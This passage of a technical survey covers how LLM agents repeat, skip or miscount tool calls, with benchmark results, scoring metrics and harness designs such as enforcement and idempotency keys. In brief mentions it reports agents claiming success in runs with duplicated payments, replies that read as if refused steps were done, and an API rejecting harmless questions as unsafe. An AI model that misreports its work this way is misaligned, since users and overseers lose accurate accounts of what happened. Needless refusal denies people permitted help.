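The result also depends on how much of each call the check compares. LangChain's trace check compares tool names. With 26 tools, one per letter, the names spell the word. With one tool, every name is `type_letter`, so the check can detect a wrong number of letters but not a wrong letter.

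### Measuring repeats, skips and first errors

An evaluator can use the required count r(x) and the completed count d(x) for each operation x to calculate how much of a run was repeated and how much is missing. The sums below are over the required operations.

```
repeat rate      = sum of max(0, d(x) − r(x)) / sum of d(x)
omission rate    = sum of max(0, r(x) − d(x)) / sum of r(x)
first divergence = the smallest t for which calls 1 to t
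                   are not the start of any correct trace
hazard at step t = runs with their first error at step t
                   / runs that reach step t without an error
```

In the invoice run where the agent skips D and looks up A and C twice, it makes nine calls. Two are surplus, so the repeat rate is 2/9, or 22%. One of the eight required lookups is missing, so the omission rate is 12.5%. The first divergence is at step 2, where the agent looks up A again. LangChain also reports the ratio of steps taken to steps expected, which is 9/8 here. That ratio would be 1 for a run with one repeat and one skip, so it can't replace the two rates.

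The repeat rate is calculated per call, while Chen and colleagues mostly report the share of runs that contain at least one repeat. That share rises with run length even if the repeat rate stays the same.

First divergence works best when the order of operations is fixed, as in the MD5 runs, where Pai and Xian used it to find the original error. If the agent may process the items in any order, a skipped item doesn't cause a divergence until the run ends.

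The hazard shows whether errors become more likely as a run continues. A run that ends early counts only toward the steps it reached. Suppose ten runs start, two have their first error at step 3, one loses its connection to the model after step 4, and one has its first error at step 6. The hazard is 2/10 at step 3 and 1/7 at step 6, because only seven runs reached step 6 without an error. The estimated chance of completing six steps without an error is 0.8 × 6/7, or about 69%.

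A run that ends because of a lost connection leaves the calculation, since the agent did not make an error. An agent that stops on its own with work left to do has skipped the rest, which counts as an error. An evaluator should also calculate a separate hazard for each kind of error, because one kind can hide another, as happened with Serval's first scoring program.

These measures describe single runs, but a user may want to know whether an agent can do the same job reliably every time. τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If the agent succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

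```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The benchmark averages this figure over its tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. CodeGym applies that more generous standard when it checks an environment, since one working program out of ten is enough.

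Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and another solves every task half the time. Both have a success rate of 50%, but pass^4 is 50% for the first and 6% for the second. An agent that occasionally loses its place in any list resembles the second. Qwen2.5-32B is closer to the first, because it never miscounted lists of ten words but nearly always miscounted lists of eleven. Pass^k does not show whether either kind of agent repeated, skipped or miscounted operations.

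### Calls that only look like errors

All of these measures depend on r(x), which is not always obvious.

An agent waiting for a job to finish may have to check the job's status several times. If the replies are "running", "running" and "done", the exact-repeat rule counts the second check as a repeat, although the agent had good reason to make it. If each reply also contains the time, no two replies match, and the rule counts no repeats even if the agent checks a hundred times a minute. Since nobody knows in advance how many checks the job will take, an evaluator can leave status checks out of the repeat rate and separately limit how often the agent may make them.

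An evaluation suite needs to count retries after errors separately, because a failed call leaves d(x) unchanged. An agent that requests a nonexistent invoice ten times therefore has no repeats by this measure. Counting identical calls that return identical errors would detect these retries. For timeouts, the suite also needs an effect log, because the trace doesn't show whether the operation went through.

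If the user asks for a fresh reading partway through the run, the scorer has to update r(x) at the point in the trace where the request appears. If it kept the value of r(x) set at the start, it would wrongly report a repeat when the agent took the new reading and miss a skip when the agent ignored the request.

A single repeat rate treats a harmless second lookup and a second payment alike, so evaluators should report reads and writes separately.

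An item can also occur twice in the input. If a list names invoice C on two lines, the lines may be for two deliveries that both need paying, or one may be a duplicate entered by mistake. In the first case r(C) is 2 and in the second it is 1, and the trace doesn't show which is right. The task has to state the rule, as Serval's did with its instruction to flag duplicates. The scorer must also keep counts instead of a set of names, because a set would treat the words "a" and "aaaa" as the same.

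LangChain's tests have a field that records whether the order of calls matters. If it doesn't, the scorer can ignore the sequence and compare only how often each call occurs. In many real jobs, only part of the order matters. For example, an agent might be free to process invoices in any order but have to check each one before paying it. A yes-or-no field can't describe such a job, so the scorer has to test each ordering rule separately.

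### How broader suites find repetition

General benchmarks often record repetition only indirectly. AgentBench, a 2023 suite of eight environments, classified runs by how they ended, with one category for runs that used up their permitted turns. That category includes both agents that keep repeating a call and agents that work correctly but slowly.

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems of cooperating agents, has separate labels for repeating a step and for ending too early. A person or a language model reads the trace and assigns the labels. This method doesn't need a list of required operations, but the labels depend on the reader's judgement.

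Later work doesn't always distinguish these errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorts the agent failures described in 27 papers into six groups, including tool-calling errors, planning failures and decline over long tasks. A repeat, skip or miscount could belong to more than one of these groups.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) test repetition directly. They ran agents on simulated websites, used a program to find identical repeated actions, and checked by hand that a faulty website had not caused the repetition. They then saved the agent's full input at the third repetition and, for more extreme cases, at the sixth. Every model they test receives the same saved input and chooses the next action.

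In one case, the agent is looking for an order from April 2023 and has clicked three times on a button that doesn't exist. A second model, o4-mini, scores the agent's next step. The agent gets 2 points if it notices the repetition and tries something else, 1 if it changes course without mentioning the repetition, and 0 if it repeats the click without noticing.

The table gives the share of saved situations in which each model scored 0.

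| Model | Repeated the action |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 in 21.3% of situations, but its result is incomplete because some of the saved texts were too long for it. Newer Claude and Llama models were not consistently better or worse than older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the action more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama-3.3-70B repeated it less often (43.8%) than Llama-3.1-70B.

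These figures show how often a model fails to stop repeating an action, not how often it starts, because every test begins with a transcript that already contains at least three repetitions. In most cases, another model wrote that transcript. The repeated actions are also ineffective, so d(x) is still 0 and a comparison of completed with required operations would find no repeats. All models ran without randomness, and Gumaan's tests showed that a model can easily reproduce an earlier failed call in that setting.

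The scoring adds some error. The judge, o4-mini, gave the same score as human annotators on 75.6% of 160 examples from all parts of the benchmark. A simple program could check whether the agent repeated an identical action, so that the judge would only have to decide whether the agent had noticed the repetition. The rules also have no score for an agent that notices the repetition and clicks again anyway.

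Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, ignore the trace and compare the environment before and after the run. Their 224 tasks use replicas of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Agents write code that calls the services, and a task requires at least 5.3 calls on average, with a maximum of 24. A program copies every table in the database at the start and at the end, then computes three sets of rows:

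```
added    = rows in the final copy only
deleted  = rows in the first copy only
modified = rows with the same key but different contents
```

Each task specifies which rows should appear in these sets and how many. If the agent has to post one message and posts it twice, the program finds two new rows instead of one. If the agent skips the message, the program finds none. The comparison covers the whole database, so it also detects changes that nobody requested, such as the deletion of an unrelated file. Pysklo and colleagues prefer this to matching calls because agents can reach the right result in different ways, and because a matching list of calls doesn't guarantee that the intended change took place.

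This method can't detect a repeat that leaves no difference in the final state, such as reading a file twice, setting a deadline twice to the same date, or creating an event twice and then deleting one copy. Whether it would catch the double payment for invoice B depends on what the database stores. If the database holds only the balance and a "paid" mark for each invoice, the run passes. If it also has a row for every transaction, those rows serve as an effect log. The final state then contains two payments and a refund for B, and the run can fail.

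### What can distort a score

When a scorer checks only the answer, an agent can get credit without doing the work. In another of LangChain's 2023 tests, the tools follow altered rules of arithmetic. GPT-4 had to divide 131,778 by 2. It called the tool and received 32,944.5, but reported the answer from ordinary arithmetic. The altered rules exposed the error, because under ordinary rules a scorer could not have told from the answer whether the agent had used the tool's result.

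Fixed inputs carry a similar risk, because a model may have seen the answers during training. KAMI, a benchmark of office-style tasks, draws new file names, texts and database records for each attempt. Two models with the same score may fail in different ways, so Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 KAMI traces from three models to find out how they succeed and fail.

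KAMI allows at most 20 turns per attempt, with one tool call per turn. In one task, the agent has to create a tree of directories and files, and Roig points out that too many failed calls can leave it without enough turns to finish. The missing files would then look like skips in the final state, although the agent might have tracked the remaining steps correctly. Repeats can lead to skips in the same way. If an agent has ten turns and needs eight for invoices and one for the answer, it has room for only one repeat. After a second, it has to leave out an invoice or the answer.

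In the same KAMI task, a model can also create the tree with one Python script in a single turn. The benchmark grades only outcomes, so the script scores the same as creating each directory and file with a separate call. A high score on such a task doesn't show that the model can keep its place over many turns.

How evaluators treat unfinished runs can change a score more than any difference between models. Leaving out Pai and Xian's unfinished MD5 runs, for example, roughly triples the success rate. It also hides early stops, one of the errors the test should find. LangChain's later Typewriter analysis instead counts a missing score as a failure, so a server error can count against the model. Reporting separate counts of correct, wrong, unfinished and interrupted runs would avoid both problems.

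The same model can perform differently on different providers. The MD5 agent produced correct digests on only one of its two providers. In 2023, LangChain left Google's Gemini Pro out of its results because of frequent server errors. The Gemini Pro interface also rejected some harmless questions as unsafe, including one that asked for 2 to the power of 3. Because a score depends on the model, the service and the harness, evaluators should name all three.

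Small samples are the remaining problem. LangChain calculates the uncertainty of a success rate p over n questions as the standard error:

```
standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

GPT-4 made one mistake on a set of 20 questions about a small database, for a score of 95% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A model with three mistakes would score 85%, with a standard error of 8 points, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The standard error formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives zero for a model with no mistakes, although 20 correct runs out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence).

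Running a model several times on the same questions averages out the randomness in how it chooses its words, but not the luck of which questions are in the test. Du and colleagues averaged five runs per model on their outside benchmarks, but one of these, ALFWorld, had only 50 problems. They trained their two smallest models three times, using a different seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) each time. They trained the larger models only once, so the results don't show how much those models might vary between training runs.

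## Keeping the record of progress outside the model

A harness can take over some or all of an agent's bookkeeping. It can show the model a record of what is done, tell it what the record means for the next step, or refuse calls that conflict with the record. It can also work through the list in ordinary code, so the model never has to track its position in the list. Earlier results on showing a record were mixed. Serval's exact reminder kept a counter correct, but Qwen3-8B often moved files that an accurate table listed as locked.

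### A project with traps

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han compared showing, telling and refusing on the same jobs. Their agent manages a simulated procurement project. The user's opening message lists the steps, such as selecting a vendor or placing an order, and their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, the user asks for the steps out of order, cancels one and drops a prerequisite of another. The user also sets traps, such as asking for a step too early or bringing up a finished step as if it were a new request. Once, the user explicitly tells the agent to repeat a finished step.

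The record of the project has four parts:

```
V   the steps
E   pairs (u, v), where step v requires step u
σ   the status of each step: to do, blocked, done or cancelled
α   the finished steps that the user has ordered again
```

To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the step's code and a work-order number that is new in every request. A program checks the line for an exact match. The step counts as done only when a valid line exists, whatever else the agent says about it.

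The researchers ran each project under four conditions:

- transcript: the agent gets no help
- checklist: the harness adds the exact status of every step to each user message
- directives: the harness works out which step the user means and adds an instruction, such as that the step is done and the agent should not redo it
- enforcement: the harness adds the same instruction and also refuses to record a step that is done, blocked or cancelled

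The checklist comes from the program that generated the project, so it is always right. For directives and enforcement, the agent's own model builds the record from the user's messages and matches each request to a step, so that record can be wrong.

A project counts as a success only if the agent makes no error in any of the 44 turns. The table gives the success rate on the same 128 ten-step projects.

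| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Without reasoning, directives and enforcement helped far more than the checklist. With reasoning, the difference between each condition and the next on these projects was small enough to be due to chance. But on fifteen-step projects with more prerequisites, the checklist raised the reasoning model's success rate from 0.63 to 0.88.

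The score of 0.98 under enforcement is little evidence of how well the agent itself tracks progress. Zhang, Kweon and Han also tested a simple program that remembers nothing and tries to carry out every step the user mentions. Using a correct record, enforcement refused all of the program's wrong attempts, and the program scored 1.00.

### Why a correct checklist was not enough

In one project, the user brought up step 10 again after the agent had finished it. The checklist listed the step as done. Qwen3-235B acknowledged this in its reply and then carried out the step a second time.

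To find out why, the researchers went back to 248 points where the user had brought up a finished step, changed one thing in the text and sampled the model's next reply again. With neither the checklist nor an added instruction, Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of samples. The checklist reduced this to 10%, and an instruction in the user's message that named the step and told the model not to redo it reduced it to 1%. When the harness put the same instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the transcript, the model repeated the step in 9% of samples.

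In most of the repeats, the model did not mention that the step was already done. It confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and ran the step again. It treated the request as a new instruction and did not check whether the step was still needed.

The model relied heavily on its own earlier reply. Erasing that reply raised repeats from 21% to 79%, similar to the increase Chen and colleagues found when they removed a completed call. But when the agent used real tools instead of written lines, repeats rose only from 9% to 13%.

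Agents also did better with a record they wrote themselves. In another condition, the agent had to mark each step as done, cancelled or to do, and the harness showed these notes back at every turn without checking them. Success on the ten-step projects was 0.70 with these notes and 0.55 with the always-accurate checklist. On the fifteen-step projects, it was 0.79 and 0.59. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that a model is more likely to follow a status it has written than one it has only read. Even so, in 44 of the 46 cases where an agent repeated a step, its own notes already listed that step as done.

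The advantage of self-written notes over the checklist depends on the scoring. When an agent declines to redo a step, it sometimes quotes the step's code and the new work-order number, and the main scoring counts that as carrying out the step. When the researchers counted such lines as quotations, the checklist's score on ten-step projects rose to 0.79, and the agent's own notes scored 0.81. The checklist is therefore better than the main scores suggest, and the evidence that self-written notes beat it is weak.

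A test with real tools avoids this ambiguity, because quoting a number doesn't call a tool. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% of 50 projects with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with enforcement. The checklist helped more in this test, but directives still did much better.

The agent performed far worse when a searchable memory replaced the transcript. The harness kept the opening message and the last two exchanges, and added whatever its search found among earlier ones. With this setup, the agent succeeded in at most 2% of projects, often because it skipped steps. Search results can show similar earlier events without showing everything that remains to be done.

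### Advice that names no item

A directive works when it identifies the step and the harness has the correct status for it. General advice is less reliable. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agents had to read some files, create exactly one issue (an entry in the project's list of problems) and write a report, while the test program made some tool calls fail. In every condition, a program already prevented duplicate writes and tracked the required steps.

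When an agent tried to finish too soon, it received either a neutral reminder that it could take one more turn or a list of pending steps with advice on how to recover. Compared with the reminder, the list and advice lowered the measured success rate by 8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, left it unchanged for GPT-4.1 mini and raised it by 1.06 points for GPT-4.1. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 are inconclusive because of missing data.

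With GPT-4o mini, the reminder led to success in 20 cases where the advice did not. In all 20, GitLab had temporarily refused a request because of a rate limit. The advised agent then made no further calls and reported the job as incomplete, although it could have tried again. The advice had ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." Gupta notes that this sentence or another part of the message could have caused the agents to stop.

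A later version of the advice included facts that the agent could not see, such as the number of an issue it had created just before the connection failed. With this advice, 161 of 192 runs reached the correct final state, compared with 142 of 192 with a neutral message. Those facts may account for much of the gain.

### When the harness has the wrong record

An agent that follows the harness's record also inherits its errors. Zhang, Kweon and Han deliberately corrupted the record on fifteen-step projects by marking unfinished steps as done, marking finished steps as not done, or deleting prerequisites. With an average of 0.8 errors per project, success under enforcement fell from 0.98 to 0.72. With 1.9 errors it fell to 0.41, and with 6.5 to 0.06. The project failed in all 12 cases where the only error was a step wrongly marked as done. Usually the agent followed the directive and skipped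 the step, so the harness had nothing to refuse.

The harness also has to identify which step each user request refers to. When another model reworded all the requests, the harness still identified the right step for about 98% of them. Yet the success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement, because a single misidentified request can make a whole project fail. Rewording didn't clearly affect agents that had only the transcript or the checklist.

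Enforcement can stop a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one, so most of the remaining errors were skips. Refusing a step can also mislead the user. When the harness refused a step and told the agent only at the next turn, 70 of 86 replies from Qwen3.6-35B read as if the work had been done. Telling the agent within the same turn, so that it could rewrite its reply, reduced this to 0 of 89.

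Having the harness refuse operations helps only if the agent often attempts ones that the record can rule out. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the harness refused changes that the airline's written policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation. Qwen3-235B attempted such changes in 24% of its runs, and its score rose from 0.39 to 0.54 with the refusals in place. Qwen3.6-35B attempted them in only 3.5% of its runs, and its score barely changed.

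Enforcement hurt performance on PM-Bench, which simulates a week in which an agent must remember to do 81 tasks at the right moment. Some are due at a set time, and others when a particular event comes up in the text. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them. The difficulty is judging when a task has become due. The score combines how many due tasks the agent chose with how many of its choices were right.

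With Qwen3.6-35B, the average score was 0.63 with the transcript, 0.72 with a displayed record and 0.55 with enforcement. The harness used the same model to judge which tasks were due, and the model recognised only 37% of them. The harness refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct. The displayed record was also best with Qwen3-235B. It even beat the agent's own notes, which had done better than the displayed record on the procurement projects.

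### When nobody knows whether a write went through

The agents in the procurement projects could find out which steps they had finished, but after a timeout an agent may not be able to. Suppose it calls pay(B) and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the service may have paid B and only the reply was lost, or the request may still be in transit. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. It hasn't lost track of its calls, but even a perfect transcript of them would not contain the number of completed payments, d(B).

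Li proves that checking the account, and paying again only if the payment is missing, can't guarantee a single payment when a request may stay in transit for an unknown time. Suppose the agent's method always gets the job done within ten minutes when the first request is lost. The agent must then send a second payment within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed for eleven minutes, every check during the first ten gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent still sends the second payment. The original then goes through as well, and B is paid twice.

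The same reasoning applies to any time limit. If the method finishes within time T, and a new payment takes time λ to appear in the account, a delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay, Δ. It can then wait Δ + λ before checking.

An idempotency key prevents retries from repeating a write. It is a label, such as "invoice-B", that the agent sends with the request. The service executes the write at most once per key and answers any later request that has the same key with the original result. The agent can therefore keep sending the request until it gets a reply.

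### How often agents duplicate a write

Li's simulated services are part of a test called LIMBO, which gives agents twelve kinds of office job, such as billing customers or announcing a software release, and causes faults at chosen writes. Each job ends with an instruction to do everything exactly once. The test comprised 25,930 runs across nine models, several of them released in the second half of 2026.

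When the service had executed a write but its reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs. They almost always checked before trying again. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1 Flash, duplicated the write in 18% of runs.

When the request was still in transit, the same six models duplicated it in 56% of runs. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The original request went through after 90 seconds, and all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still produced a duplicate. They usually waited as long as the service's documentation said new records take to appear, but that period doesn't include any time the request spends in transit.

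In a third kind of fault, the network delivers a request twice without reporting any error. The frontier models duplicated 74% of these writes, and an agent can do nothing afterwards to prevent the duplication.

Being able to check whether a write had gone through could lead agents to duplicate it more often. They duplicated writes in 13% of runs with a fault when they had no way to look them up, compared with 28% to 31% when they could look them up but the writes had no key. Agents usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened, when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted a result that didn't yet show the delayed payment.

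Originally, only two of the services' eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted a key. Li then made all eleven accept one and otherwise changed only the tool descriptions. Across four models, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Keys on some writes | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, write executed | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in transit | 61% | 9% |
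| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again. In tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

Waiting was a good alternative only when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a harness that waited an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

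Some common protections increased errors. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model sees the error. Adding this behaviour lowered the share of runs without duplicates or skips from 72% to 50%. In another test, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any retry. The model then asked the human operator less often, and its rate of duplicating delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

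Agents claimed success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain.

Keys could also stop some repeats by agents that have lost track, although Li tested them only on faults in the services. If the harness makes the key from the invoice number, a second pay(B) thirty calls later has no effect. The service would process both payments if the agent generated a new key for each call, and Li recommends that the harness fix one key per intended operation. Keys can't reveal a skipped payment, because the service has no record of which payments the user wanted.

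### Letting a program go through the list

The harness can also let the agent run code, so that the model doesn't have to track its place in the list at all. For the invoice job, the agent can write and run a short for-loop that calls get_amount for every invoice. *ProgAgent* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary tool calling because the results stay in the program's variables, and the harness adds only the program and its printed output to the transcript. The program tracks the position in the list and computes the total of 360 and the mean of 45.

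This works only if the program gets the full list. In WhatCounts, agents with a Python tool still miscounted, possibly because they made mistakes copying the list into the code. A program that reads the list from a file or a tool avoids that risk.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with ordinary calls for 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark of tool use. A model passed a task if it made all the required calls with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with programs as with ordinary calls. The table shows some of the results.

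| Model | Ordinary calls | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

The bottom three models failed because they wrote line breaks as the two characters `\n` instead of starting a new line, so any program longer than one line crashed. One syntax error in a program can make every call in it fail, whereas an agent that makes ordinary tool calls may still get most of them right.

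Most of these tasks are short. In another 32 tasks, models had to make between 7 and 48 independent calls in a single step. Ten of the 14 models made every call correctly without a program, so many recent models can handle lists of this length. GPT-5 improved from 71.9% to 96.9% with a program. On longer lists, Claude Sonnet 5 started to skip calls at around 70 to 72 items when it worked without a program, while its programs covered all 100. This limit is based on only a few test lists.

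Programs also seemed to help when each call depended on an earlier one, and were 18.8 percentage points more accurate for chains of twelve or more calls. But the functions returned only their own arguments, so a model that wrote a program had to work out the intermediate values itself. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't show how well programs pass real results from one call to the next, which is where a variable should help most.

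### When each item needs judgement

A for-loop is enough for adding up amounts, but not for judging whether a customer's complaint is justified. When a job needs that kind of judgment, the harness can keep the list in code and call a model separately for each item.

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes two tools of this kind, built into a coding agent called Volt. The agent makes one call that specifies a file of items, a prompt to apply to each item and the required answer format. With LLM-Map, the harness sends each item to a model in a separate request, up to 16 at a time. With Agentic-Map, it starts a separate agent for each item, and that agent can use tools and take several steps. A database records whether each item is pending, running, completed or failed. The harness checks the format of each answer, retries the item if the format is wrong, and saves the answers in another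 file. The agent that made the call can then write a program to count the answers or add them up.

The model doesn't have to keep track of which items are finished, and a longer list doesn't lengthen its transcript. It could still misjudge an item, but this would not make it lose track of its progress.

Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt on OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about large collections of text, such as how many entries belong to a given category. They compared Volt with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write its own scripts to split up the text. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead on texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt was ahead at every length from 32,000 tokens upwards, with a lead of 12.6 points at 512,000.

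These averages leave out tasks where a model recognised the published data and answered from memory. Including those tasks narrows the gap to 2.3 points (74.3 against 72.0). Volt also manages its transcript differently from Claude Code, so the map tools may not explain the whole difference.

Separate requests work poorly when the answer for one item depends on another. If a request contains only invoice F, the model can't detect that F is a duplicate of C. The agent has to compare them in code first or give the model both. Separate requests also don't prevent repeated side effects. If a sub-agent sends a payment and then fails, the harness will start that item again, so the payment still needs an idempotency key.

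A simpler method is to put several actions into one call. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) had GPT-5.1 fill in a web form with 28 fields. With batches, the agent made 10 tool calls instead of 38, finished in 105 seconds instead of 245 and used 41% fewer tokens. Vardanyan didn't report whether it made fewer mistakes. With fewer turns, an agent has fewer chances to lose its place, but it can still leave out a field when it writes the batch. Batches also suit only actions that don't need a check in between. If choosing a country changes the fields that follow, the agent has to look at the form again before it continues.

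### Who should control the sequence

Pai and Xian argue that a model can run a long, exact procedure by itself if the harness keeps its reasoning in the transcript. They object to the habit of handing control of such procedures to a hand-written program and leaving only small text tasks to the model. Their strongest evidence is that gpt-oss-120b completed all 196 dependent calls of MD5 and returned the correct digest on several inputs.

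With reasoning enabled and only the transcript to track its progress, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 16 of 32 fifteen-step procurement projects. When the opening message also said to perform each step once, it completed all 32, still without an outside record.

The main reason to keep the record in code is reliability. In the procurement projects without reasoning, two models with transcript scores of 0.38 and 0.25 both reached 0.98 with enforcement. On its better provider, the MD5 agent got 21 of its 34 completed digests right, and nearly half of the runs that produced no digest stopped within the first 24 calls. A payment system could not accept either figure, and the four-line for-loop that describes an MD5 round does not make these errors.

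Pai and Xian use MD5 as a test because anyone can check the result, and they don't recommend computing it this way. Their argument matters most for jobs where nobody can write the procedure down in advance. But every step of MD5 is fixed and requires no interpretation, so success on it doesn't show that a model can keep its place while also making difficult judgements.

Those who favour code disagree about whether the model should write it. Ehrlich and Blackman prefer a fixed operator in the harness, because a model may write a good script in one run and a poor one in the next. They compare this to the way structured commands such as `for` and `while` replaced free jumps between lines of a program. They concede that their case may weaken as models improve. Results from Patel and colleagues suggest the same, since the older GPT models that did badly with programs failed on line breaks, while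 all three GPT-5.6 models gained from writing programs.

None of these studies compared repeats and skips when one model worked through the same long list using ordinary calls, a program it wrote itself and a map operator, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. For a job like the eight invoices, though, keeping the record outside the model is clearly better, because a program can determine the next item without any judgement and asking the model to keep track only adds a risk of error.
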